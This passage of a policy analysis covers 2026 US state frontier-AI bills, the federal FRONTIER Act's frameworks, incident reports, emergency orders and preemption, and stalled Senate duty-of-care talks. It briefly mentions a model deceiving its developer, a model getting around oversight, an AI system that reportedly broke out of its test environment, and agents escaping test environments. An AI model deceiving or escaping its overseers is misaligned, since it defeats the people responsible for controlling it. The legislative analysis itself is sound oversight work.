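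Utah's child protection plan requirement would have applied only to the largest model developers, so it would not have covered a company that ran a popular companion chatbot on another company's model. The Nebraska Legislature's *Legislative Bill 1083* (2026) covered any chatbot provider with at least $25 million in annual revenue, whether or not it trained models. It capped fines per violation at $50,000 for chatbot companies and $1 million for large frontier developers. Utah's bill set fines of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and the same amounts applied to breaches of the child protection plan.

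The public safety provisions of these bills were slightly stricter than California's law. The Utah and Nebraska bills would have required developers to report a theft of model weights even if it injured nobody, and a loss of control that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. Both bills would have protected all of a developer's employees who raised concerns, not only its safety staff. Nebraska's attorney general could have changed the coverage thresholds by regulation, while Massachusetts's S. 2630 would have let the attorney general only recommend changes.

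### Why sponsors joined the two plans

The sponsors justified the bills by saying that chatbots had already harmed children. The Upper Cumberland Business Journal's *Series of lawsuits has alleged that AI chatbots contributed to the deaths* introduces the Tennessee bill with those lawsuits. In Nebraska, Storer's *Introducer's Statement of Intent* (2026) cited recent events and warnings from AI companies and independent experts about risks to children and public safety. Fiefia told the Deseret News (2026) that AI was already shaping children's lives and that the rules had not caught up.

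The two subjects are connected. On the floor of Utah's House, Fiefia, the bill's sponsor, said that a teenager named Adam had learned from a chatbot how to end his life, and that the company had rushed the chatbot out to beat a competitor and ignored its own safety protocols. If that is right, a duty to follow a published plan is meant to prevent this kind of failure, which could do far more harm with a model that helps people make weapons.

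The pairing also had political advantages. Chatbots that talk to children concern most voters more directly than catastrophic risk does. When Nebraska's committee heard the bill on February 9, nobody testified against it, and its supporters included Mothers Against Media Addiction, the Nebraska Catholic Conference, the Nebraska Family Alliance and the attorney general's office. Few of these groups would normally attend a hearing on catastrophic risk. President Trump's December 2025 executive order against state AI laws also made an exception for child safety, which gave Republican sponsors some hope that the White House would not oppose their bills.

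Andrew Doris of the Secure AI Project, the advocacy group that also took part in the Illinois negotiations, testified for Nebraska's bill. He later told a state advisory council in Tennessee that the bill there fell within the exceptions because it focused on child safety and transparency and set no rules for how companies build models, according to StateScoop's *AI safety bill advancing in Tennessee was narrowed after White House feedback*.

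### The White House and Utah's HB 286

Utah was an unlikely place for a fight with a Republican president, since Republicans hold large majorities there. In 2024, the state passed the first law aimed specifically at generative AI. Fiefia, a Republican from Herriman, announced HB 286 on January 19, 2026. His announcement in Utah Policy, *Rep. Doug Fiefia introduces legislation to protect children and public*, noted that most AI companies had already voluntarily promised to write safety plans, and cited a campaign figure that 90 percent of Utah voters supported the bill. But some Utah AI policy experts told the Deseret News that Fiefia's proposals might slow progress and bring the state into conflict with the Trump administration.

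A House committee approved the bill unanimously, and the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, who campaigns for AI regulation, endorsed it. Fiefia told the committee that the bill would not interfere with development or algorithms, and that companies would only have to tell the state how they planned to keep children and the public safe, and report incidents.

Meanwhile, White House officials spoke to Fiefia, the bill's sponsor, several times over about two weeks to try to persuade him to drop it, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which relied on an unnamed source familiar with the talks. By this account, the officials offered no changes that would make the bill acceptable, and one said Fiefia could do nothing to satisfy him.

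The White House then put its opposition in writing in *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), a one-sentence memo from its Office of Intergovernmental Affairs dated February 12. The office was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable" and contrary to the administration's AI agenda. The memo gives no legal argument and does not object to any specific clause. Axios reported on February 15 that the memo went to Kirk Cullimore, the Republican majority leader of Utah's Senate.

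In reply, Fiefia, the bill's sponsor, thanked the White House for its engagement and acknowledged that the two sides "did not fully align". Fiefia also said that any responsible AI policy had to be founded on transparency, accountability and clear guardrails. At a Politico event in Washington on February 19, Governor Spencer Cox, also a Republican, objected more directly to the administration's interference in state policy on AI and child safety, according to KUER's *Trump is pressuring Utah on an AI bill* (2026).

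Within days of the memo, House Majority Leader Casey Snider moved to "circle" the bill, which in Utah means to set it aside without a vote. UPR's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026) reports that the House never returned to it, and BillTrack50 (2026) lists it as dead on March 6.

House Speaker Mike Schultz came closest to giving a substantive reason. Cabrera (2026) reports in *As White House blocks Utah AI bill* that Schultz could understand the administration's concerns about a state law "telling the federal government around what to do on national security". Those concerns are hard to reconcile with the bill, which excludes the federal government's lawful activity from its definition of catastrophic risk, lets companies redact material to protect national security, and allows federal reporting rules to substitute for the state's. A better argument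 would have been that states should leave national security to the federal government, but the White House did not make it in the memo.

ParentsRISE!, a group that includes parents who have lost children to online harms, wrote to the governor and legislative leaders asking them to revive the bill, which it called "the bare minimum". Advocates put up billboards aimed at David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser. On March 3, more than 50 Republican legislators from 22 states asked the president to ease the pressure on Utah and other states, according to Mintz's *White House Announces Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026). In their letter, they also relied on the executive order's exceptions.

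Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026) quotes Melissa McKay of the Child First Policy Center, a Utah advocacy group, who blamed the bill's death on confusion and conflicting opinions that the memo had created. Fiefia gave much the same account in NPR's *Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI* (2026). The timing supports their account, although both had backed the bill and had reason to blame an outsider. The bill had unanimous committee support but lost its floor vote days after the memo, and the speaker referred to the administration's concerns when explaining why. The memo had no legal force, so Utah's House leaders were free to ignore it but chose not to.

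They did not treat every AI bill this way. Fiefia's other proposal, a Companion Chatbot Safety Act, passed the House during the same weeks, and Schultz said the House would "for sure" move forward with it. That bill would make chatbots remind minors every hour that they are not talking to a human, and ban content that promotes self-harm. These rules govern how a product behaves, and in that sense are more intrusive than a duty to publish a plan. The White House apparently cared less about how heavily a state regulated than about whether it regulated the developers of frontier models.

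### Nebraska keeps the chatbots and drops the framework

Nebraska's Banking, Commerce and Insurance Committee voted 7 to 0 to advance LB 1083, but an amendment first replaced the bill's entire text with Senator Dave Murman's LB 939, the Saving Human Connection Act, according to the Nebraska Legislature's *Committee Statement* (2026). Murman's text does not address catastrophic risk. It would require chatbot companies to put users' well-being ahead of profit and keep minors away from humanlike features, and it would let users and parents sue them.

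The same statement makes two small errors about the original bill. It puts the threshold for chatbot companies at 10 million monthly users in the United States, although the bill sets it at one million. It also lists sexual abuse material among the child safety risks, although the bill's definition does not include it.

The replacement did not advance either. The legislature indefinitely postponed LB 1083 on April 17, according to LegiScan's *NE LB1083* (2026). On the same day, a different chatbot measure, the Conversational Artificial Intelligence Safety Act, became law as part of a bill on agricultural data privacy. FastDemocracy's *LB 525* (2026) records 49 votes in favor, which is every member of Nebraska's single chamber. Linking child protection to catastrophic risk had attracted support for LB 1083, but it did not commit supporters to the catastrophic risk provisions. Once legislators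 had a more direct way to protect children, they did not need a bill that also regulated frontier developers.

### Tennessee's 94 votes

Tennessee's bill had much the same content as Utah's but got further. Jason Zachary, the deputy speaker of the House, and Senator Ken Yager, both Republicans, sponsored it as HB 1898 and SB 2171. According to LegiList's *HB 1898*, it covered a public safety plan, risk summaries that developers could publish in a longer document such as a system card, and a child safety plan for large chatbot providers.

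Trade groups opposed the Tennessee bill. Bos (2026), in *Tennessee SB 2171/HB 1898*, wrote to a Senate committee on behalf of NetChoice, an association of internet companies, which strongly opposed the bill but shared the goal of protecting children. Mann (2026), in *TN HB 1898*, argued on behalf of CCIA that the bill was not adequately tailored to keeping young people safe online. This objection has some merit because most of the public safety plan has nothing to do with children, although sponsors would reply that they never claimed it did.

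The White House treated Tennessee's bill differently from Utah's. Doris told Tennessee's advisory council in April that the administration had reviewed the bill and that legislators had written its feedback into the text. StateScoop reports that amendments narrowed the bill considerably, but could not establish which of them came from the White House. It lists the $500 million revenue threshold, the minimum of a million monthly users and the exemption for academic research among the narrowing features. All three were already in Nebraska's bill in January, so they may have come from the shared model text. The exclusion of customer service and video game chatbots is not in Nebraska's bill and looks more like a concession. Doris also had a reason to stress the administration's involvement, which made the bill safer for Republicans to support.

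The Senate sent its version back to the Commerce and Labor Committee on April 15. The House passed HB 1898 by 94 votes to 0 the next day, but the Senate gave it only a first reading, according to LegiScan's *TN HB1898* (2026). BillTrack50 (2026) lists the Senate bill as dead on April 24, and a June research plan from the State of Tennessee (2026) confirms that the proposal did not pass.

The unanimous House vote probably overstates how firmly Tennessee's legislators wanted the law, because the Senate had just shelved the bill and the 94 members who voted for it risked very little. The vote is still evidence against the idea that Republicans object to framework duties in principle. If Doris is right, the White House was also willing in April to negotiate over the kind of bill it had called unfixable in February, but because Tennessee's Senate never voted, nobody knows whether it would have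 accepted the result.

### Other states and the 2027 sessions

Minnesota had a stricter proposal. According to track.mn's summary, *HF 4532* would require a safety and security protocol and reports to the attorney general, and would let people harmed by AI sue. None of the five main bills gives the general public that right.

Lists of frontier AI bills sometimes also include Vermont, Virginia and Connecticut, but there is little evidence for counting them. According to Botero and Zweifel-Keegan, Vermont's H.341 mixes rules for foundation models with rules for automated decisions, so it at most partly resembles California's law. Their list of states with bills on catastrophic risk, from early in the 2026 sessions, omits Virginia and Connecticut. This tentatively suggests that Virginia's HB 713 and SB 365 and Connecticut's SB 5 did not require safety frameworks at that point.

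None of the five states carries unfinished bills over into 2027, so sponsors who want another vote must refile them for the sessions that open in January. Utah is the most likely to reconsider its bill early, since Schultz said the House would keep studying Fiefia's proposal.

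## The FRONTIER Act in the US House of Representatives

The FRONTIER Act is a bipartisan bill that would make safety frameworks a legal duty throughout the United States. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released an early version in June 2026 as part of a much larger draft. Obernolte introduced the bill, H.R. 9925, on July 23. Much of its text follows the California, New York and Illinois laws, but it goes further by having a federal official set minimum contents for frameworks and letting the secretary of commerce order a developer to stop using a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. In exchange, states would lose some of their power over frontier developers. The main dispute has been over how much power they should lose, and Trahan proposed to change that part again in November.

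### The June draft and the July bill

Obernolte and Trahan released the Great American AI Act on June 4 with two other Republicans and two other Democrats. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) notes that President Trump had signed an executive order on voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models days earlier. The 269-page draft drew on several existing bipartisan bills, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Most of it did not concern frameworks. For example, it would have required employers to disclose when AI was a substantial factor in a mass layoff, and it would have ordered a study of liquid cooling in data centers.

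The frontier provisions came first. The Office of Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) presented them as a way to raise the leading state laws to national standards. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's body for testing AI models, would have run the system. The framework duties would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them.

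Seven weeks later the sponsors introduced only the parts that concerned the Commerce Department, with substantial changes. The fine for breaking the framework rules stayed at up to $1 million per violation per day.

| | Great American AI Act draft, June | FRONTIER Act, July |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum contents for frameworks | Commerce Department may set them | A new under secretary must set them within 180 days |
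| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Summaries of internal-use risk | A reporting channel but no schedule | Every three months, or on another agreed schedule |
| Emergency orders | None | 45 days, then 90 days, renewable |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None |
| State laws displaced | Those aimed at AI model development | Those on transparency, outside checks and incident reports |
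| Expiry | Three years | None |
| Money for the agency | $100 million a year authorized for three years | Only fees that cover the cost of registration |

### What a developer would have to write and follow

The July text of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require a large frontier developer to write, implement, comply with and publish a framework that applies to all its frontier models. California's law uses the same verbs. The bill measures size by spending on AI as well as revenue. The framework would be due a year after enactment or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later. The required topics follow California's list of ten but omit two. The first is how the developer applies mitigations. The bill refers to reviewing "such mitigation", but no item on the list requires the developer to describe any. This looks like an accident,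 since the bill defines a framework as a set of protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate" catastrophic risk, and a document with no mitigations would hardly meet that definition. The second is managing the risks of internal use, including a model that gets around oversight. This topic was in the June draft, so someone must have taken it out. The bill partly addresses these risks elsewhere by requiring developers to decide whether a model is safe to use internally and to send the government a summary of internal-use risks every three months.

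Much as in Illinois, the developer must review its framework every year and justify material changes. It may black out trade secrets and security details in the public version, but it must send the government the full text, whereas Illinois only requires the developer to keep it.

### Why a federal minimum is different

The three state laws leave most of a framework's content to the developer. For example, a company's framework might promise to "consider additional safeguards" if a model could help an amateur make a pathogen. A California official can check that the framework covers the topic and that the company did consider safeguards, but cannot object that considering them is not enough.

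H.R. 9925 would let the government reject a developer's framework because of its content. A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would have to issue "minimum requirements for frontier AI frameworks" within 180 days of enactment and review them every year. A rule could, for instance, require a developer to tie each threshold to a test result, or to name the safeguards it will apply when a model crosses one. A framework too vague to meet the requirements would be illegal. New York's new office can also make rules, but none of the three states requires an official to set minimum requirements for the framework as a whole.

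The bill doesn't guarantee a demanding minimum, however. The rules must "address" each topic on the list, and an under secretary who disliked regulation could do that with little more than a list of headings. The June draft explicitly mentioned rules on thresholds and methods, but it made them optional and ended the power to issue them after three years. H.R. 9925 makes rules compulsory and permanent but gives less guidance on their substance. Their content would therefore depend heavily on the under secretary, whom the secretary of commerce would choose.

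The bill also has a drafting gap. The section that requires frameworks does not require developers to follow the under secretary's rules, and the fines apply only to violations of that section. The Office of Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* says that frameworks must conform to the minimum requirements, which is plainly what the sponsors want, and a court would probably agree with them. But a developer facing a large fine could reasonably argue that it had not violated the section that carries the penalty, and one extra sentence in the bill would remove that argument.

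The timetable is another weakness. The under secretary would have 180 days to publish draft rules, take public comments and respond to them, and the office does not exist yet. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, points out that a single line in the definitions creates it. The June draft authorized money for CAISI and let it pay technical experts above normal government rates, but the July bill does neither. If the rules came late, the framework duty would still begin after a year, and developers would be writing frameworks with no federal minimum until the rules arrived.

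### Incident reports and fines

A critical safety incident under H.R. 9925 includes unauthorized access to model weights or loss of control of a model, even if nobody is hurt. California, New York and Illinois count these events only if they cause death or injury. The June draft went further and counted any "failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures". Read literally, that would have included every time a user tricked a model into answering a question it should have refused, so a developer might have had to file thousands of reports. The July bill instead counts harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized, and a model's deception of its developer outside a test if the deception shows a materially higher risk.

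As in Illinois, all frontier developers would have 72 hours to report an incident, and 24 hours to alert the authorities if lives are in imminent danger. Reports would go to the under secretary and would have to state whether the incident involved internal use. Members of the public could also file reports confidentially.

The release from Lori Trahan's office announcing the bill includes a statement about an advanced AI system that had broken out of its developer's test environment that week. Such an escape would probably count as loss of control under the bill, which does not define the term.

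The fines would be much larger than those in the state laws. Each day a violation continues would count as a separate violation, so a developer that ignored its own framework for a month could owe $30 million, ten times the maximum for a repeat violation in New York or Illinois. Smaller frontier developers would also be liable for breaking the rules that apply to them. The attorney general could sue to collect the fines and to get a court order requiring compliance.

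Any state attorney general who has signed up to receive the reports could also sue over violations, but a federal lawsuit over the same violations would put the state's case on hold. The Act would override some state rules but let states enforce the federal ones. State enforcement would matter if a future administration lost interest in the law.

### Emergency orders

H.R. 9925 also gives the secretary of commerce a power that was absent from the June draft. The secretary could suspend or restrict a developer's work on a frontier model, its release or its use inside the company, if the model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The process has several steps:

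1. The secretary makes a preliminary determination and gives the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. If the risk is too urgent for that, the secretary can act first and must explain why in writing.
2. The provisional order takes effect when the developer receives it and lasts at most 45 days.
3. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing. The secretary must hold it and decide within 30 days of the request, and has the burden of showing adequate evidence.
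4. To keep the restriction, the secretary must issue a final order before the provisional one lapses, with a written finding of fact. It lasts 90 days. The secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, but only on a fresh finding each time.
5. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., and then appeal.

An order must state the conditions for lifting it, and the secretary must lift it once the developer meets them or the risk has passed. Unless the secretary decides otherwise, the order also covers modified versions of the model and later models trained substantially on its outputs. This would stop a developer from avoiding an order by training a near copy. The penalty for disobeying an order is up to $10 million per violation per day, and anyone who willfully disobeys could go to prison for up to ten years.

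A court could block a provisional order only on a claim that the law or the secretary's authority is unconstitutional, so a mistaken order could keep a model off the market for six weeks. A court could set aside a final order only if it was arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. Filing a lawsuit would not suspend the order.

The threshold is also lower than the word "imminent" suggests. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is only a foreseeable and material risk of a disaster. A model that could plausibly help someone build a biological weapon arguably presents that risk today, even if the attack is years away. A court might interpret the phrase as requiring more urgency, but if the sponsors mean that the disaster itself must be close, they should state that in the definition.

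In return, the bill would make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground that it poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could go to court to stop any other attempt. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted in the Office of Lori Trahan's *What They're Saying*, valued the bill partly as an alternative to improvised action by the executive branch. The limit is easy to get around, though, because it applies only when catastrophic risk is at least a substantial part of the reason for a restriction. An official who relied on trade policy or the government's purchasing rules could argue that it did not apply.

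An emergency order would let the government decide whether to stop a release in the most serious cases, regardless of what the company's framework allowed. None of the three state laws gives an official this power, and the Seoul commitments left the decision to the company.

### From a freeze to a floor

The June draft's broad preemption clause would have blocked for three years any state and local laws that specifically target the development of AI models, according to the Office of Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. It would have left in place laws that apply to everyone, rules on how people use AI, and the right to sue under common law. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that the draft would not override the existing state frontier laws. DLA Piper thought it could override all three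 of those laws, which fits the summary better because they specifically target model developers.

In July the sponsors made the clause narrower but permanent. H.R. 9925 would bar states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas:

- disclosures about catastrophic risk,
- outside audits and verification related to catastrophic risk, and
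- incident reports to the government.

States could still regulate the businesses and people who use AI, protect minors from harm, and set rules for their own purchases. The child protection plan in the Utah, Nebraska and Tennessee bills would probably have survived this clause, but much of the public safety plan would not.

Trahan's office lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of laws the clause targets, but the wording is less clear. "New" obligations could mean any that go beyond federal law, or only those that a state creates after Congress acts. Under the second reading, all three laws would remain in force. The word "enforce" supports the first reading, because states can enforce only laws they already have.

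A second problem is that the clause covers the disclosure of a framework but not the duty to write or follow one. California could argue that it may still fine a company for breaking its own framework, as long as it does not require the company to publish it. By the same logic, a state could pass the kind of ban on unreasonably dangerous models that New York removed from the RAISE Act, since a ban is not a disclosure, an audit or an incident report. Congress would then have stopped states from asking developers for documents but let them ban the models. The sponsors surely don't intend that odd result, but the clause leaves it open, which could lead to years of litigation.

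The preemption clause's timing is worse for states than its scope. The clause has no start date of its own, so it would apply as soon as the bill became law, while federal frameworks and compliance audits would not be due for up to a year. California's SB 53 is already in force, so on the sponsors' reading of the clause, developers there could be left without an enforceable framework in the meantime. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which supports the bill, asked Congress to leave state laws in place until their federal replacements are ready.

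Trahan's revised provisions of November 19, 2026, would instead make the federal rules a floor. States could then require more than Congress did, so the stricter parts of the New York and Illinois laws could remain in force, and Massachusetts could go ahead with independent testing every four months. A floor would also largely solve the timing problem, because state duties would continue while the federal ones were starting up. The drawback is less uniformity, since a developer could still face different rules in every state that chose to add to the national minimum.

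### The case for uniform rules and the case against

Obernolte and Trahan need votes from people who hold opposing views on preemption. In November 2025, President Trump called for one federal standard in place of 50 state regimes (Jung, 2026). In *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, Jung, of the technology policy group TechFreedom, argues that displacing state laws will still require a deal between the parties.

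The sponsors also argue for uniformity, in milder terms. Scott Peters, a California Democrat, praised H.R. 9925 for setting clear national standards instead of a patchwork, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Jay Obernolte. In Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), Obernolte promises developers "clear rules of the road" and ties the bill to American leadership in AI. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, likes that the bill sets one standard for the few companies at the frontier and leaves everyone else free.

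The argument for preempting a patchwork of state laws gets stronger as those laws diverge, and Massachusetts may soon provide a clearer example of divergence than the three existing laws do. A more persuasive case for a federal law is that it would do things state laws do not, such as set minimum contents for frameworks and stop a dangerous release. But a federal floor could do both without displacing any state law, so preemption is better understood as a concession to win votes than as a necessary part of the design.

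Critics thought in June that the draft gave up too much. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Sacha Haworth, director of the Tech Oversight Project, told the Washington Examiner that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling" and gave up child safety, civil rights and consumer protection laws for nothing. Her point about the ceiling was fair, at least for laws on model development, but her second claim went too far. The draft spared general laws and rules on the use of AI, and it offered framework duties, audits and whistleblower protection in return.

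In *Congress Should Do Something*, Charlie Bullock (2026) of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good. After the sponsors narrowed the preemption clause, Bullock praised H.R. 9925 as by far the best AI safety bill in any jurisdiction, though still with flaws to fix. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI and Nat Purser of AVERI also preferred the new version. Trahan's office chose which statements to publish, so they are a poor guide to opinion in general, but Bullock's change of position is decent evidence that the amendment addressed the objection to preemption.

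Others remained unhappy with the July bill. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that it would still preempt state safeguards and gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. *Congress moves at tech pace*, another LessWrong critique, says more precisely that an employee could report an incident through the bill's public channel but would have no protection against being fired for it. The June draft had provided for reinstatement and double back pay. State whistleblower laws seem to fall outside the three areas the bill would preempt, so employees in California and Illinois would probably keep their current protection.

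The same critique warns that H.R. 9925 would displace state laws even though its own duties might not survive a court challenge. The bill has no clause that would revive the state laws if a judge struck down the federal duties. If the bill set a federal floor instead, the state laws would remain in force after such a ruling.

### Waiting in committee

LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House referred the bill to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space and Technology Committee on July 23. On September 9 it was still pending in Energy and Commerce, with the same six sponsors who had released the June draft. The two lead sponsors could not put the bill to a vote themselves. Both sit on the Energy and Commerce subcommittee that handles commerce and trade, but neither has a leadership role on the full committee, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*.

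On June 9, Trahan told reporters that something needed to happen in 2026 but that she could not predict how long it would take, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bipartisan AI Framework Open to Changes, Key House Democrat Says* (2026). In late August, the advocacy group Public Knowledge endorsed the bill, and a statement archived by Capitol Releases welcomed the group's help in broadening the coalition and pressing for the bill's consideration.

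Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that House committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer and that none had reached the floor by September 17. It is unclear whether the FRONTIER Act was one of them. Its last confirmed step is referral to the two committees. Trahan's November provisions do not change the bill's status, because the text of H.R. 9925 stays as introduced unless a committee or the full House amends it. They came about six weeks before January 3, 2027, when the bill will lapse if Congress has not passed it.

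## Senate negotiations and rival plans in Congress

In September 2026, three senators seemed close to introducing a bill that would have required AI developers to take reasonable care against catastrophes, which is a different duty from having a safety framework. The talks stalled before any text appeared. Senator Maria Cantwell, who was not one of the negotiators, published a stricter plan in October. In November, three House members outlined a framework bill, the SAFE AI Act. An older Senate bill relies on government testing.

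| Plan | Main duty on developers | How the government could stop a release | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar talks | Take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic risks | By a decision that the developer could challenge in court | Stalled in September 2026 |
| Cantwell's plan | Meet federal safety standards | No release until an independent audit confirms compliance | Principles, October 2026 |
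| SAFE AI Act | Have a safety framework and report incidents | Emergency power over models that pose a serious and immediate danger | Outline, November 2026 |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Submit models for Energy Department testing | No release unless the developer complies with the testing program | Introduced in 2025 |

### The Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar talks

The negotiators were Majority Leader John Thune, a Republican; Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican; and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. On September 10, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators might introduce a bill the following week.

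Most of what is publicly known about its contents comes from two Reuters stories with unnamed sources. Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, relied on two Senate aides, a lobbyist involved in the talks and another person familiar with them. They described four elements:

1. Developers of the most advanced models would owe a "duty of care" to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks.
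2. The government could block the release of a model it considered unsafe.
3. The developer could challenge that decision in federal court.
4. States could not enforce their own laws on certain risks from AI models, such as help with designing nuclear or biological weapons.

Three days later, Rozen (2026) added in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* that the commerce secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps and could send government auditors to test its products. Reuters could not establish what would count as "reasonable". In mid-September these were still negotiating positions, not the terms of a bill.

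The FRONTIER Act would preempt state laws according to the type of duty they impose, whereas in the fourth element the senators were apparently sorting them by type of risk. If their list of risks was short, California might have lost the power to enforce a framework's commitments on biological weapons but kept the power to enforce those in the same framework on loss of control.

The senators also disagreed about who would run the safety tests, which Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, identifies as the main dispute. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts. Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, wrote on X that meaningful legislation would require testing by the national laboratories. By September 11, a day after the optimistic report, Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, was predicting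 difficulties. Cantwell's objections mattered because Republicans could not reach the 60 votes usually needed without several Democrats.

President Trump was another obstacle. On September 14, he said that existing authorities gave the government adequate tools, which Rozen took as a sign that he would not sign new rules. Thune told Axios that Trump was "not really dug in" against guardrails (Kight, 2026, *Thune believes Trump is willing to listen on AI guardrails*). Thune had good reason to say so, since few senators want to take a difficult vote on a bill that the president will veto.

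The talks had stalled by September 29. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that Cruz and Klobuchar had both told Semafor the committee would not act before the November elections. Cruz said there was still no bipartisan agreement. Thune was still working on a bill in early October, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

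### How a duty of care differs from a framework duty

A framework duty like California's binds a developer to rules it writes for itself, whereas a duty of care is a standard of conduct set by law. A developer can therefore follow its own framework and still breach a duty of care.

Suppose a framework promises only a written test of a model's knowledge of how to make a pathogen. The developer runs the test, publishes the result and releases the model. In California, it has kept its promise. Under a duty of care, an official could ask whether a careful developer would also have tested if the model could help a beginner do the laboratory work. Conversely, a developer that promises four weeks of outside testing and stops after three has broken its framework, even if three weeks was reasonable.

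A duty of care gives developers less reason to keep their frameworks vague, because a vague promise is no defense. It can also become more demanding as testing methods improve, without a new law. But there is little agreement on what precautions are reasonable for a frontier model, so a developer might learn that its own were inadequate only when an official or a judge said so. A good argument for having both duties is that published frameworks would reduce this uncertainty, because they show what other developers do and courts often consider common practice when deciding what is reasonable.

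People usually invoke a duty of care in lawsuits, after someone has been hurt. The version Reuters described would have let the commerce secretary act earlier by demanding proof and sending auditors, so its strength would have depended heavily on who held that office.

### What campaign groups asked for

On September 16, five days after the first Reuters story, 20 organizations and five individuals wrote to Thune and the Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer. The signatories of the letter, which ARI (2026) published, included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen, the Future of Life Institute and the socially conservative Institute for Family Studies. They demanded, at a minimum, that the government rather than the companies set binding safety standards, that independent audits of models be mandatory, and that states be free to go further than federal law.

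The duty of care only partly met the first demand, because the government would have enforced a standard that nobody had yet defined. The proposed preemption conflicted with the third demand.

ARI, short for Americans for Responsible Innovation, had published a more detailed design in August. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* calls the state framework laws necessary steps but objects that they do not guarantee adequate frameworks. Its blueprint would keep the published framework and add federal minimum standards. A framework would have to cover five areas:

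- chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats
- offensive cyber capability
- automated AI research
- harmful manipulation
- autonomy, including loss of control

In each area, the developer would explain how it tests for the risk and why those tests are good enough. It would define its thresholds by test results or model behavior, and say when it would notify the federal authorities. Government examiners would check whether the developer follows its framework and whether the framework is adequate. ARI models part of this on the Federal Reserve's permanent supervision of the largest banks. Developers would also send the government confidential reports every three months on how far they had automated their own research.

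The regulator would update the standards periodically but could never let safety margins fall below those of the previous cycle. This rule would stop companies from quietly weakening their commitments, as they can under a voluntary system, but it could also make mistakes hard to correct. If a required test turned out to be useless, the regulator would have to show that dropping it did not reduce safety, which people could dispute for a long time.

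ARI's emergency power is more limited than the one in the FRONTIER Act. An order to halt a model would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, while a provisional order under the FRONTIER Act could last 45 days. Under the terms discussed in the Senate talks, the developer would have had to challenge the order in court. ARI's version is better on this point, because a company that had to sue over a mistaken order could lose weeks of sales before a court acted. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, also wants a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosures, court review and a way for Congress to override the decision.

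Under ARI's blueprint, a developer could satisfy a state requirement by meeting a federal one that covered the same conduct and was at least as protective. Other state laws would remain in force. The system would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it. In a separate list of conditions, ARI says that a federal law below ARI's minimum should not preempt any state law on frontier AI.

### Cantwell's plan

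Cantwell released six principles on October 7, without legislative text. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) calls for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI, to write measurable standards for AI systems that could cause catastrophic harm. The standards would cover cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, and AI agents that escape their test environments. Open-source models would get specialized standards.

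The government and outside experts would test models continuously. Developers would have to disclose risks and mitigations and report safety incidents, including "unsafe recursive self-improvement", in which a model develops itself or other models without human instruction. Developers could not release a model until an independent audit had confirmed that it met the standards.

That last condition goes further than the FRONTIER Act, which lets a developer release a model unless the commerce secretary orders otherwise. It also depends on standards and auditors that are not ready. ARI, which wants strict rules, acknowledges that no healthy market of private verifiers exists yet. The condition would effectively ban new frontier models if it took effect before the standards and auditors were ready, but if Congress delayed it until then, developers could release models for years without meeting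 it.

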